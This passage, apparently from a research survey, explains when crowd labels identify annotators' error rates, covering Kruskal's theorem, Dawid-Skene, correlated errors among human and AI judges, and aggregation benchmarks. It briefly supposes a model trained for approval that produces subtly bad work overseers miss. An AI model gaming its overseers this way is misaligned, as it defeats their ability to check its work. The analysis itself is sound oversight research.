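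A theorem that Joseph Kruskal proved in the 1970s covers any number of labels. Write each annotator's confusion matrix with one row for each true label. Its Kruskal rank is the largest number *I* such that every set of *I* rows is linearly independent, which means that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. Suppose that there are *K* true labels, all of which occur, and three annotators with Kruskal ranks *I*<sub>1</sub>, *I*<sub>2</sub> and *I*<sub>3</sub>. If the annotators err independently and

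*I*<sub>1</sub> + *I*<sub>2</sub> + *I*<sub>3</sub> ≥ 2*K* + 2,

the votes determine every matrix and every class frequency, except for the names of the classes.

With two labels, the three annotators' Kruskal ranks must total 6, so each annotator must respond at least slightly differently to good and bad items. A five-point scale requires a total of 12 out of a possible 15, which leaves some slack, but not enough for an annotator who treats grades 4 and 5 identically. That annotator's confusion matrix has two equal rows and therefore a Kruskal rank of 1, so the total cannot exceed 11. Only the other two annotators can then tell a 4 from a 5, which brings back the two-annotator problem for that pair of grades.

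Allman and colleagues extended the theorem to larger groups of annotators by dividing them into three teams and treating each team's combined answers as a single, more detailed answer. This helps when there are more kinds of items than labels, as with the earlier 1,000 items, which were good, subtly bad or plainly bad although overseers could only say "good" or "bad". Having more frequencies than unknowns does not guarantee that the votes determine the parameters. Four overseers supply 15 frequencies for 14 unknowns, but Allman and colleagues cite an example by the statistician Leo Goodman in which the frequencies the model can produce vary in only 13 independent ways, so infinitely many parameter settings match the same votes. With five overseers, the votes do determine the parameters, except for a set of parameter values that has probability zero.

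The overseers in that example were interchangeable, which might make it one of the exceptions. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) uses a theorem that covers this case. If annotators are interchangeable and each of *C* hidden classes has its own distribution of labels, recovering those distributions takes at least 2*C* − 1 labels per item, and that number is enough. For three kinds of item, that is again five labels per item. With enough items, someone who knew there were three kinds could learn from the votes that overseers call them good 90%, 70% and 10% of the time.

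The same rule would require 1,999 labels for each picture in WebVision, an image collection with 1,000 classes. Liu and colleagues need only three labels, however many classes there are, because they assume that the rows of the confusion matrix are linearly independent. That assumption can't hold if there are three kinds of item and only two possible answers.

### Making do with pairs

Few projects have many items labelled by the same three people. Ibrahim and colleagues' work on pairwise co-occurrences therefore used only how often two annotators give each pair of answers, which takes less data to estimate. These pairwise frequencies are not enough by themselves, because with two classes one can assume a different share of good items, adjust every annotator's matrix to match, and reproduce all the frequencies exactly, no matter how many annotators there are.

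A specialist for each class closes the gap. A specialist is an annotator who almost never gives that class's label to anything else. If B says "heron" only for herons, A's answers on the items B calls herons show how A labels herons. Nobody needs to know in advance who the specialists are. A's answers on the items to which a colleague gave a particular label are a blend of the rows of A's matrix. The algorithm looks for the most extreme blends, which come from the specialists. Ibrahim and colleagues also proved a version that needs no specialists but requires two separate groups of annotators whose patterns of error are varied enough, in a precise geometrical sense.

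### Naming the classes

None of these results determines which name belongs to which class, and a five-point scale allows 120 ways to assign the names. The modeller has to choose one by making an assumption, for instance that most annotators do better than chance.

This assumption is mild when there are two classes and annotators mostly tell them apart. It is much stronger when most people get some kind of item wrong, because the modeller then has to name that kind too.

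### One label per item

Many training sets have a single label per item and no record of who gave it. Researchers who work on such data usually estimate one confusion matrix for the whole dataset, called a noise transition matrix. A learner can find out how often items of a recognisable kind receive each label. It then has to infer from that frequency both the probability that such an item is good and the rate at which annotators err.

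More than one split can fit the same labels. Liu and colleagues show that if a kind of item is labelled "positive" 70% of the time, all such items may be positive, with annotators mislabelling 30% of them. Or 70% may be positive, with annotators mislabelling 10% of the positives and 23.3% of the negatives. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) point out in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* that one solution is always to assume that annotators never err and the noisy labels are the truth. A learner that adopts this solution will imitate its overseers, including their errors.

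The classic way to find annotators' error rates is to use anchor points, which are items that certainly belong to a particular class. If a program is certainly bad, the rate at which annotators call programs like it good is, by definition, their error rate on bad programs. One anchor point for each class is enough to determine the whole matrix of error rates, provided that the matrix is the same for every item.

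Zhang and colleagues need only assume that anchor points exist somewhere in the data. Label noise always makes the classes look more alike, so their method selects the solution that fits the data and whose cleaned-up predictions differ most from item to item. Suppose the clearest items receive the label "good" 90% of the time and the worst ones 10%. If those extremes are anchor points, the annotators' error rate is 10%. If they are not, the error rate could be anything from zero to just under 10%, and the remaining uncertainty would come from the items themselves.

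Items whose class is certain also tend to be easy, so an error rate estimated from them can be too low for harder items. In the example of 1,000 items, using the plainly good and plainly bad ones as anchor points gives an error rate of 10%. But overseers approve of the subtly bad items 70% of the time. If the 10% error rate is applied to these items and *q* is the probability that one is good, then 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) must equal 0.7, so *q* is 0.75. The correction has raised the apparent probability that these items are good from 70% to 75%, even though all of them are bad.

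Another approach borrows labels from similar items. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that each item has the same true label as its two nearest neighbours, so they treat the three items' labels as three annotators' answers for one item. Zhu and colleagues proved that the resulting equations have a unique solution if the matrix is invertible and annotators choose the right label more often than any particular wrong one.

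How often neighbours share a class depends on how the computer measures similarity. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the assumption that neighbours share a class held for 99.99% of items when the network that measured similarity had learned from correct labels. That figure fell to about 88% when 20% of the network's training labels were wrong, and to about 79% when 40% were wrong. On a version with 100 classes, it was between 65% and 68% when 40% were wrong. The nearest neighbours of a program with a hidden flaw may also be sound programs that look just like it.

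Features of the items can serve as extra annotators. Liu and colleagues proved that one label per item is enough if the learner has at least as many informative features as there are classes, and those features are independent of one another given the true label. In their test on CIFAR-10 with 30% of labels wrong, better-separated features cut the error in the estimated matrix to about a quarter. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) applies Kruskal's theorem to items that carry several labels, so a picture's label for one class can help expose errors in its label for another.

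### Errors that vary from item to item

None of this works if the confusion matrix can vary freely from item to item. Suppose overseers call a program good 70% of the time. It may be a good program that they reject 30% of the time or a bad one that they approve 70% of the time. If every program has its own matrix, votes on other programs provide no evidence about which is right, and more votes on this one only measure the 70% more precisely.

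This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' main theorem, which states that three informative, independent labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the matrix at a single item. The theorem also requires every true label to have some probability of occurring at that item. That condition makes sense for a set of items that share the same features, where some items are good and some are bad. But a single program either has a security hole or doesn't, so all its votes come from one row of its matrix, and which row it is can't be determined from the votes.

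Practical methods limit how the matrix can vary. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, assume that the closer two items are, the more similar their matrices are. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) describes other restrictions, such as a cap on the error rate. A strict enough cap would rule out items that mislead most people. The paper also adds an assumption about how the true label helps to generate the item, so that the items themselves carry information about their labels.

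Zhu and colleagues fitted separate matrices to local groups of similar items. In simulations where 60% of the labels were wrong and errors depended on the item, this raised the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.7% to 77.4%. On the 100-class version it lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%, probably because each local matrix had 10,000 entries and too little data to estimate them.

In *Noisy Label Learning with Instance-Dependent Outliers*, Nguyen, Ibrahim and Fu (2024) assume that each annotator has one confusion matrix for most items, and that a minority of items, the outliers, can depart from it in any way. They show that one annotator's labels are not enough to identify the outliers, even when outliers are known to be rare, because a flexible enough learner can always treat the odd labels as correct.

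Labels from several annotators can expose items on which one annotator departs from their usual behaviour. Suppose that A, B and C call ordinary good items good 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and ordinary bad items good 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. These rates define two points in a three-dimensional space. Any ordinary item whose class is uncertain lies on the straight line between the points. An item with approval rates of 10%, 80% and 30% lies well off the line, because B has departed from B's usual behaviour and the others have not, so the method can flag it.

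Nguyen and colleagues proved that, given enough data, their method finds exactly the outliers and recovers the correct classifier. The proof requires that the outliers lie off the line (or its equivalent for more classes), that they make up no more than half the data, and that the user can set an upper limit on their number. It also requires either specialists and near-anchor points or a sufficiently varied set of ordinary items. If the user sets the limit too high, the only effect is that the method also discards some ordinary items.

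The researchers tested the method on 2,514 photographs that 100 Mechanical Turk workers had labelled with an average error rate of 43%. It produced a classifier that was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 81.1% for the best alternative. For each method, the researchers assigned the class names in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. They note that inspecting a few anchor points would settle the names in practice.

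Misleading items can still lie on the line. If A, B and C approve of a bad item 70%, 65% and 60% of the time, it falls at the same point as an ordinary item with a 75% chance of being good. The interchangeable overseers in the earlier example always have equal approval rates, so they can never produce a point off the line. The method finds items that mislead annotators in an unusual combination, so it misses a bad item that every annotator approves of as often as a good one.

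### A false belief that all overseers share

That last case is the most serious limit on what labels can settle. Suppose overseers judge 1,000 programs, of which 500 are good and 500 are bad. A hundred of the bad ones have a flaw that every overseer mistakes for sound design. Each overseer also slips at random 10% of the time and gives the opposite of the intended answer. Apart from these slips, their votes depend only on their belief that 600 programs are good and 400 are bad.

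Now imagine another set of programs, of which 600 are good and 400 are bad, and suppose overseers are mistaken only when they slip. Every pattern of votes has the same probability as before. With three overseers, for example, about 438 programs receive three votes for "good" in either case. The probabilities also match for each individual program, so inspecting the programs as well as the votes doesn't help the learner distinguish the two cases. It can learn to predict from a program what overseers believe about it, just as it can learn to predict whether the program is good.

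Because Kruskal's condition holds, the Dawid-Skene model has only one solution here, apart from the names of the classes. With enough data, the fit converges on 600 good programs and overseers who are right 90% of the time. Their true accuracy is 82%, since they misjudge most of the flawed programs. The model recovers the hidden variable that best explains why overseers agree, which is a false belief if they all share one.

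A dissenter does not necessarily help. Suppose overseer D recognises the flaw and makes only the random slips, so that D's true accuracy is 90%. If A, B and C share the false belief, the model scores D against that belief and estimates D's accuracy at 82% and theirs at 90%, exactly the reverse of the true figures. The model also fits all four overseers' votes perfectly, because given what A, B and C believe, their slips are independent of D's answers.

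If E recognised the flaw too, D and E would agree with each other more often than the model predicts. We could tell from this discrepancy that the model had left something out, but we could not tell from the votes which group was right.

Assuming that overseers' labels are conditionally independent given the true label rules out a shared false belief. That assumption is false here, as it was for the earlier 1,000 items. Anyone who knew the true labels could see this by counting how often overseers approve the same bad programs.

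Without the true labels, one can only check whether votes agree more than chance would predict within the groups that the model has inferred. Those groups follow the false belief, and within them the votes are independent. Such checks can detect some correlated errors, whose effects on accuracy the next section measures. But passing them shows only that some hidden variable, not necessarily the truth, makes the votes independent. Inferring people's values from their choices runs into a similar problem. Whether a stronger learner would adopt the false belief depends on how it generalizes as well as on the labels.

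When a belief is only partly shared, the votes can reveal more. In the original example, overseers approved of the subtly bad items 70% of the time. Five votes per item would be enough to show that a kind of item with this approval rate exists, but not whether it consists of good items that are hard to appreciate or bad items that are hard to catch. Anyone applying the rule that most overseers beat chance would class them as good. Someone would have to establish the true labels of a few by other means to find out that they are bad.

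## When overseers make the same mistakes

Suppose three annotators label the same items good or bad, and the two classes are equally common. Annotators 1 and 2 always give the same answer, perhaps because one copies the other, and they are right 70% of the time. Annotator 3 works alone and is right 90% of the time. The best rule is to follow annotator 3 whenever the other two give a different answer.

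A model that assumes conditional independence does the opposite. With answers coded as +1 and −1, as before, the product of the pair's answers is always 1, and the product of annotator 3's answer and either of theirs averages 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The three-annotator formula from the previous section then gives

*c*<sub>1</sub> = √(1 × 0.32 / 0.32) = 1 and *c*<sub>3</sub> = √(0.32 × 0.32 / 1) = 0.32,

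which means an accuracy of 100% for each member of the pair and 66% for annotator 3. The inferred labels are simply the pair's labels. They are wrong 30% of the time, and the model attaches no doubt to any of them. A majority vote would choose the same labels, but a split of two to one at least looks uncertain.

Adding good annotators helps surprisingly slowly. Suppose someone fits the Dawid-Skene model to unlimited data from the pair and several other people, who work independently and are also right 90% of the time. With two or three of these others, the maximum-likelihood fit still puts the pair's accuracy at 100%. The fitted accuracies become roughly right only when there are four.

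The formula can also give wrong estimates when the copying is imperfect. Suppose three annotators are each 80% accurate, but two of them are both wrong on 7.2% of the items, instead of the 4% expected if their errors were independent. The formula then estimates that those two are 85% accurate and the third is 76% accurate.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Chu, Ma and Wang (2021), in *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions*, looked for shared mistakes in two crowdsourced datasets. In one, LabelMe, Mechanical Turk workers sorted 1,000 photographs into eight kinds of scene, averaging 2.5 labels per photograph. Of these workers, 61.0% mislabelled street scenes as "inside city" and 44.1% mislabelled open country as forest. In the other, a set of music clips, 63.6% of annotators mislabelled metal as rock and 38.6% mislabelled disco as pop.

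These percentages count the people who made a mistake, not how often they made it. They also don't prove that workers tended to make the mistake on the same items, which is the correlation that matters here. If every worker called 30% of the streets "inside city", but each mislabeled a different random set, the Dawid-Skene model would describe them correctly. Its assumption fails when workers mislabel the same streets, which is likely to happen where many of them confuse the same classes.

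Ambiguous instructions are one plausible cause of shared mistakes. A street in a town is arguably also inside a city, and workers who read the categories the same way will make the same choice. Some items are also misleading. Chu and colleagues give the example of a bird so small in the picture that anyone might mistake it for an airplane against the sky.

Shared training has a similar effect on groups of people. *Max-MIG* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical case in which 60 experts judge whether medical images show a malignant growth, 50 from one hospital and five from each of two others. Junior doctors who learned from the same senior doctor repeat that doctor's mistakes, so the largest hospital's habits determine the majority vote. Methods that assume the experts make errors independently are also biased towards that hospital.

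Each cause needs a different remedy. A project can rewrite its instructions, recruit from several hospitals, and stop people from seeing one another's answers. Misleading items are harder to deal with, because they mislead new recruits too.

### How many independent votes a group is worth

A standard formula from survey statistics measures how much information correlation destroys. Let *r* be the average correlation between two annotators' errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same items. The average of *n* equally correlated measurements has a variance of (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times that of a single measurement, whereas the average of *m* independent ones has 1/*m* times that variance. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent votes:

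*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/*r* and never exceeds it. For the 1,000 items in the earlier example, where a tenth are subtly bad, the correlation between two overseers' errors is 0.24. So 25 overseers are worth 3.7 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 4.1.

The formula concerns the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to the accuracy of a majority vote. In the same example, the majority of three independent overseers, each 84% accurate, would be right on 93% of the items. The majority of the actual overseers is right on at most about 91%, however many of them vote.

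The most detailed measurements of shared errors come from AI judges rather than people. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, and the most common label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Two similar datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

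To measure the effect on accuracy, Kohli simulated judges with the same confusion matrices as the real ones for easy, medium and hard items, but with independent votes. The simulated judges' majority vote was right about 94% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the real judges' majority vote and 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items; if they had voted independently, we would expect fewer than one. The Dawid-Skene model did slightly worse than the majority vote, at 70.7%, although it did slightly better on one of the other datasets.

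Choosing models from different companies hardly lowered the correlation, which was about 0.39 between companies and 0.44 within them. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Kohli also estimates that groups of people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI judges. That comparison deserves little weight. The human estimate draws ten labels for each item at random from the pooled human answers, as if annotators were interchangeable, so it doesn't use any individual's record. It also treats the majority answer in that pool as correct, so it doesn't count mistakes that most people share.

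The formula suggests that money is better spent on reducing the correlation between judges' errors than on adding judges. At a correlation of 0.39, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth 2.6. Halving the correlation among the original nine would raise their worth to about 3.5.

### Detecting dependence

With trusted labels, one can count the errors that judges share and compare that count with the number expected by chance. Since even independent annotators tend to fail on the same hard items, Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty. In 10,000 shuffles, the average correlation between judges' errors stayed around 0.06 and never came near the observed value of 0.39.

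Without trusted labels, one can look for contradictions in the estimates. Three annotators are just enough to work out their accuracies, so with four annotators there are four different threesomes to do it with, and under independence all four must agree. Here is what happens when annotator 4, who is independent and 90% accurate, joins the three from the start of this section:

| Threesome used | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
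|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 100% | 100% | 66% | – |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 100% | 100% | – | 66% |
| 1, 3 and 4 | 70% | – | 90% | 90% |
| 2, 3 and 4 | – | 70% | 90% | 90% |

The estimates contradict one another, so the four annotators cannot all be independent. The votes don't establish that 1 and 2 are the ones who make the same mistakes, because 1 and 2 could also agree by always being right. If 3 and 4 were then each 66% accurate and tended to make the same mistakes, so that they agreed on 82% of items instead of the 55% that independence would give, every pattern of votes would be exactly as common as before.

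Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues developed this comparison of groups of three in *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020). They also found a test that needs only three annotators. The share of good items in a finite set is always a ratio of whole numbers, such as 412 out of 1,000. If the equations for independent annotators give an irrational number for that share, the annotators' errors in that set can't be exactly independent. The test is too sensitive to be of much use, because almost any real set of labels contains some small correlation.

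The size of the contradictions between threesomes is more informative. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues trained four classification programs on separate features of the same data to make their errors as independent as possible. On an artificial dataset where this worked well, the threesomes agreed to within about one percentage point and the estimated accuracies were close to the true ones. On a collection of emails, the estimates were good for one class, where the programs' errors were nearly independent, and inconsistent for the other, where the errors were more strongly correlated. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate where the method works and where it fails, so the examples don't show how often it would succeed.

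Overseers can pass the test even when their errors are correlated. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues conjectured that, for yes-or-no labels, the errors must be uncorrelated if all four threesomes agree. They proved that the corresponding claim is false for numerical estimates, where errors that are all equally correlated also pass. They left the question open for labels, but the shared false belief described in the previous section is a counterexample. Every threesome there gives each overseer an accuracy of 90%, although the overseers' errors on bad programs are strongly correlated.

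Chance also produces small contradictions, so the test needs pairs of annotators who have judged many of the same items. Crowdsourced data with two or three labels per item rarely includes enough such pairs.

### Splitting each class into subtypes

Anyone who finds or suspects dependence has to put some other assumption in place of independence. Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, divide each true class into hidden subtypes. Their model, called EBCC for "enhanced Bayesian classifier combination", extends the Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene by letting an annotator's reliability differ from one subtype to the next. If a share τ<sub>*km*</sub> of the items in class *k* belongs to subtype *m*, the probability of the votes on an item in that class is

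Σ<sub>*m*</sub> τ<sub>*km*</sub> Π<sub>*j*</sub> θ<sub>*jm*</sub>(*k*, *v<sub>ij</sub>*).

Annotators are independent within a subtype but not within the class as a whole, because a vote carries information about the subtype.

A model that leaves out subtypes can reach the wrong conclusion with almost complete confidence, even if its average rates are correct. In the earlier example, an item that 18 of 25 overseers called good was about five times as likely to be subtly bad as to be good. Suppose a model without subtypes has the correct average rates, with overseers approving 90% of good items and 21% of bad ones. Multiplying the probabilities for all 25 votes then gives odds of about 100,000 to one that the same item is good.

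Older models of correlated annotators had trouble with missing labels and large crowds. Li and colleagues designed EBCC to handle both, and it had the highest mean accuracy of the ten methods they compared on 17 real datasets.

EBCC assumes that a limited number of subtypes explains all the dependence between annotators. This works well for misleading items but badly for copying, because a copier follows the other person on every kind of item. The votes also don't determine which class a subtype belongs to, so even with a prior that favours competent annotators, EBCC can still classify the subtly bad items as "good".

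### A confusion matrix that everyone shares

Chu and colleagues start from a guess about how people work. When annotators feel confident about an item, they rely on their own expertise and make their own mistakes. When they are unsure, they fall back on common sense, and so make the mistakes that everyone makes. Their model, CoNAL, therefore gives each annotator a personal confusion matrix and adds a common one, *G*, for the whole crowd. The probability that annotator *j* gives label *l* to item *i*, whose true label is *k*, is

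ω<sub>*ij*</sub> *G*(*k*, *l*) + (1 − ω<sub>*ij*</sub>) θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*, *l*),

where the weight ω<sub>*ij*</sub> lies between 0 and 1. A small neural network computes this weight from the features of the item and the identity of the annotator.

Suppose the common matrix mislabels birds as airplanes 60% of the time and an annotator's own matrix does so 5% of the time. If the common matrix has a weight of 0.1 for a large, clear bird, the chance of the mistake is about 10%. If it has a weight of 0.9 for a distant speck, the chance is about 55%. The weight is high for everyone who looks at the speck, so their mistakes coincide.

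The two kinds of matrix could easily become interchangeable during fitting, leaving no way to tell personal confusion from common confusion. Chu and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards differences between the two kinds of matrix, which improved the classifier's accuracy on both LabelMe and the music clips.

CoNAL assumes that annotators' labels are independent given the true label and the item's visible features, rather than given the true label alone. It also assumes a single pattern of shared confusion, so it doesn't fit a crowd in which each hospital has its own. Unlike GLAD, it can represent items that most people get wrong. But, as before, the labels alone can't show that the majority is wrong about those items.

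### Couplings between annotators

Another approach leaves the items alone and models the links between people. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, borrow a model that physicists use for magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up. With votes *v<sub>j</sub>* coded as 0 or 1, the probability of a set of votes on an item whose true label is *y* is proportional to

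exp(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *h<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*y*)</sup> *v<sub>j</sub>* + Σ<sub>*j*<*k*</sub> *W<sub>jk</sub>*<sup>(*y*)</sup> *v<sub>j</sub>v<sub>k</sub>*).

The number *h<sub>j</sub>* describes annotator *j*'s own tendency to vote 1, and the coupling *W<sub>jk</sub>* describes how strongly *j* and *k* tend to vote 1 together. If every coupling is zero, the annotators are independent again.

When the couplings are the same for good and bad items, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but the weights account for the dependence. If the pair from the start of this section were independent, their agreement on "good" would multiply the odds that the item is good by (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. If they agreed on 80% of items, they would both be right on 60% and both wrong on 20%, so the factor would be 3. If they always agreed, it would be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, the same as for one person. Annotator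 3's vote multiplies the odds by 9, so it outweighs the pair in all three cases.

When the couplings differ between the classes, the degree of agreement among judges is itself evidence about an item's class. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a case in which judges produce a moderate majority for "no" on negative items but are almost unanimous on positive ones, usually for "yes" but sometimes for "no". Each judge is right more often than not. A near-unanimous "no" therefore indicates a positive item, but a rule that assumes independence treats it as overwhelming evidence for a negative one, however many judges vote. With enough judges, almost no mistakes remain if near-unanimity in either direction is instead treated as the sign of a positive item.

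The researchers tested the models on six AI judges, who decided whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. They fitted every model without using the correct answers:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same couplings for both classes | Separate couplings for each class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
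| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

These gains are larger than Kohli found for any method of combining votes, though Kohli did not test Ising models and the tasks were different. They also come from a favourable setting, in which a few judges each labelled every item, up to 3,000 in all. Six judges have only 15 pairwise couplings to estimate. The 461 workers who labelled the weather tweets form 106,030 pairs but supplied only 1,720 labels, too few to estimate a separate coupling for each pair.

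The Ising model assumes that dependence comes entirely from links between pairs. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether the model is needed by comparing how well the independent and coupled models predict held-out items.

### Using the items as a second witness

Cao and colleagues propose Max-MIG, a method that allows annotators' mistakes to be correlated in almost any way. It trains two predictors of the true label. One takes only the item, such as a medical image, as input, and the other takes only the annotators' labels. Training rewards the predictors for agreeing when their inputs come from the same item and penalises them for agreeing when their inputs come from different items, so they can't score well by always giving the same answer.

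This works if the item and the labels have nothing in common except the true label, because the two predictors can then agree only by predicting it. Copying among annotators does no harm, since knowing who copied whom doesn't help the predictor that sees the image. Cao and colleagues proved that the method finds the best possible predictors given unlimited data, provided that some of the annotators err independently and their labels contain all the information the crowd has about the truth. Nobody needs to know who these annotators are, and the rest may copy them or one another.

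Cao and colleagues tested this by simulating five experts with different blind spots, who labelled the small photographs in CIFAR-10. They then added five juniors who each copied one of two experts and so contributed no new information. Adding the juniors reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained with AggNet, which assumes independence, from 86.1% to 63.9%. With Max-MIG, accuracy was 86.3% without the juniors and 86.7% with them.

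Misleading items break the assumption that makes this possible. If a bird looks like a speck in a picture, the annotators' labels depend on how it looks as well as on what it is, and the predictor that takes the picture as input can learn to use the same cue. Chu and colleagues found in simulations that shared confusions of this sort made Max-MIG's classifier less accurate. If all overseers share a false belief, the two predictors would learn to agree on the false answer.

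### What no model of dependence can guarantee

The same votes can fit two accounts of who shares mistakes with whom, as they did for the four annotators in the table of threesomes. Biostatisticians met the same problem when they tried to estimate the accuracy of medical tests without knowing which patients were ill. Albert and Dodd warned in 2004 that different assumptions about how the tests depend on one another can fit the results almost equally well but imply different accuracies. A good fit is therefore little reason to trust one model of dependence over another.

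One could try to avoid the choice by assuming nothing about dependence. But then no rule for combining votes is guaranteed to beat the most accurate single annotator, according to an earlier result cited in *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (Mazzetto, Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, 2023). For example, if all annotators give identical answers, combining them gains nothing. Following the best annotator instead requires trusted labels to identify that person, because the votes can point to the wrong people, as they did in the copying example.

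When the annotators' accuracies are known, it is possible to guarantee a minimum accuracy for their majority vote. Mazzetto and colleagues describe a calculation that finds the worst case for the majority among all the forms of dependence consistent with the known facts. Take three annotators who are each right 70% of the time. If nothing else is known, their majority might be right only 55% of the time, because each error could be shared by exactly two of them. If each pair is also known to agree on 58% of items, the majority must be right at least 73% of the time. Anyone can measure agreement from the votes, but the accuracies have to come from trusted labels or from a lower limit that someone is prepared to vouch for.

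The UK AI Security Institute argued in 2026 that combining correlated evidence is still an unsolved problem in AI oversight. Training also makes this harder, because correlation depends on the items as well as the overseers, and training can change the items. If a model trained to win approval produced subtly bad work half the time, the correlation between overseers' errors in the example of 1,000 items would rise from 0.24 to about 0.38. An unlimited number of overseers would then be worth 2.7 independent votes instead of 4.1, and measuring the correlation before training would not reveal the change.

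## How well the truth is recovered on real crowdsourced data

Researchers test error models on crowdsourced data that also has reference answers, because the crowd's votes alone aren't enough to tell whether a model has found the right answers. They fit each model to the crowd's labels only, then count how many of the inferred labels match the reference answers. On average, the better models are one to three percentage points more accurate than the majority vote, but on individual tasks they can be around ten points better or worse.

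### Seventeen methods on five tasks

In the best-known comparison, *Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing* (2017), Zheng, Li and colleagues ran 17 methods on five datasets. In four of these, workers chose from a fixed list of answers. The four tasks were to decide whether two product listings described the same thing, whether a tweet was positive about a company, how relevant a document was to a topic, and what age rating a website deserved.

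| Task | Possible answers | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product matching | 2 | 3 | 89.66% | 93.66% |
| Tweet sentiment | 2 | 20 | 93.31% | 96.00% |
| Document relevance | 4 | 4.9 | 54.19% | 61.30% |
| Adult-content rating | 4 | 8.4 | 36.04% | 36.05% |

No method came first on every task. Dawid-Skene (1979) and two close variants that add priors to it did best overall, and Zheng and colleagues recommended Dawid-Skene as robust in practice.

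Other models did worse than majority vote, which doesn't model workers' errors. One called ZC, which gives each worker a single accuracy, scored 48.21% on document relevance, six points lower. Its score also fell once there were four or more labels per document. Zheng and colleagues suspect that poor workers easily mislead ZC, and the average worker on this task was right only 53% of the time.

How a model is fitted also matters. Like Dawid-Skene, VI-BP has a confusion matrix for each worker, but it estimates the matrices with a different approximation. It tied for first place on the tweets, at 96.00%, and scored 64.64% on the products.

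In the fifth dataset, workers rated the strength of an emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The plain average of the ratings missed the reference score by a mean of 12.0 points. The three models that weighted workers by their estimated quality missed it by 12.2, 13.9 and 16.4 points, probably because they estimated it badly.

### Why confusion matrices helped with products

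About 12% of the product pairs were true matches, so answering "different" every time would be 88% accurate, almost as accurate as the majority vote. Zheng and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which combines the share of true matches that a method finds with the share of pairs it labels as matches that are real matches. Dawid-Skene raised the F1 score from 59.05% with the majority vote to 71.59%.

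We can estimate the number of pairs in each category from the two scores. Of roughly 1,000 true matches, the majority vote found 620, ZC 520 and Dawid-Skene 660. The majority vote also declared nearly 500 false matches, ZC a little over 100 and Dawid-Skene just under 200. ZC avoided false matches by rejecting many true ones, whereas Dawid-Skene found more true matches than the majority vote and declared fewer false ones.

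Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the task. One visible difference proves that two products are different, but confirming a match means checking every feature. Workers were therefore much more reliable on different products than on identical ones, and a single accuracy figure can't represent that gap.

Suppose a careful worker recognises 70% of matching pairs and 99% of mismatched pairs, while two colleagues each recognise 50% and 95%. The careful worker calls a pair the same and the colleagues call it different. A model with one accuracy per worker puts the three at about 96%, 90% and 90%, and gives odds of more than three to one for "different", even without accounting for how rare matches are. A model with confusion matrices includes how rarely the careful worker calls a mismatched pair the same. It gives odds of about 2.6 to one for "same", even after accounting for the rarity of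 matches.

### Whether modelling helps on average

*Truth Inference at Scale* argues that earlier experiments made the models look better by using data with few labels per item or unreliable workers. Real projects usually collect five or more labels per item and screen their workers. According to the paper's abstract, most models do worse than the majority vote under those conditions.

*Truth Inference at Scale* compared nine earlier models with the majority vote on 19 datasets. The majority vote was right 81.96% of the time on average, and seven of the nine models did better, the best being BCC at 83.52%. But these gains are small and unreliable. Of the nine, only GLAD beat the majority vote consistently enough to pass a statistical test at the 5% level, and with nine models tested, one pass could be luck. The one-number model that the paper introduced passed at the 2.5% level, with the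 same average accuracy as BCC.

EBCC, the model that splits each class into subtypes, has a stronger record. After winning the 17-dataset comparison by Li and colleagues, it came first again when other researchers reran it. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *A Light-Weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing*, used the 19 datasets from *Truth Inference at Scale* and one more. EBCC averaged 83.9%, Dawid-Skene 82.7% and the majority vote 81.5%. Here are seven of the 20:

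| Task | Labels per item | Labels per worker | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | EBCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks in pictures | 39 | 108 | 75.9% | 88.0% | 86.1% |
| Relevance of search results | 5.8 | 88 | 73.1% | 82.6% | 74.4% |
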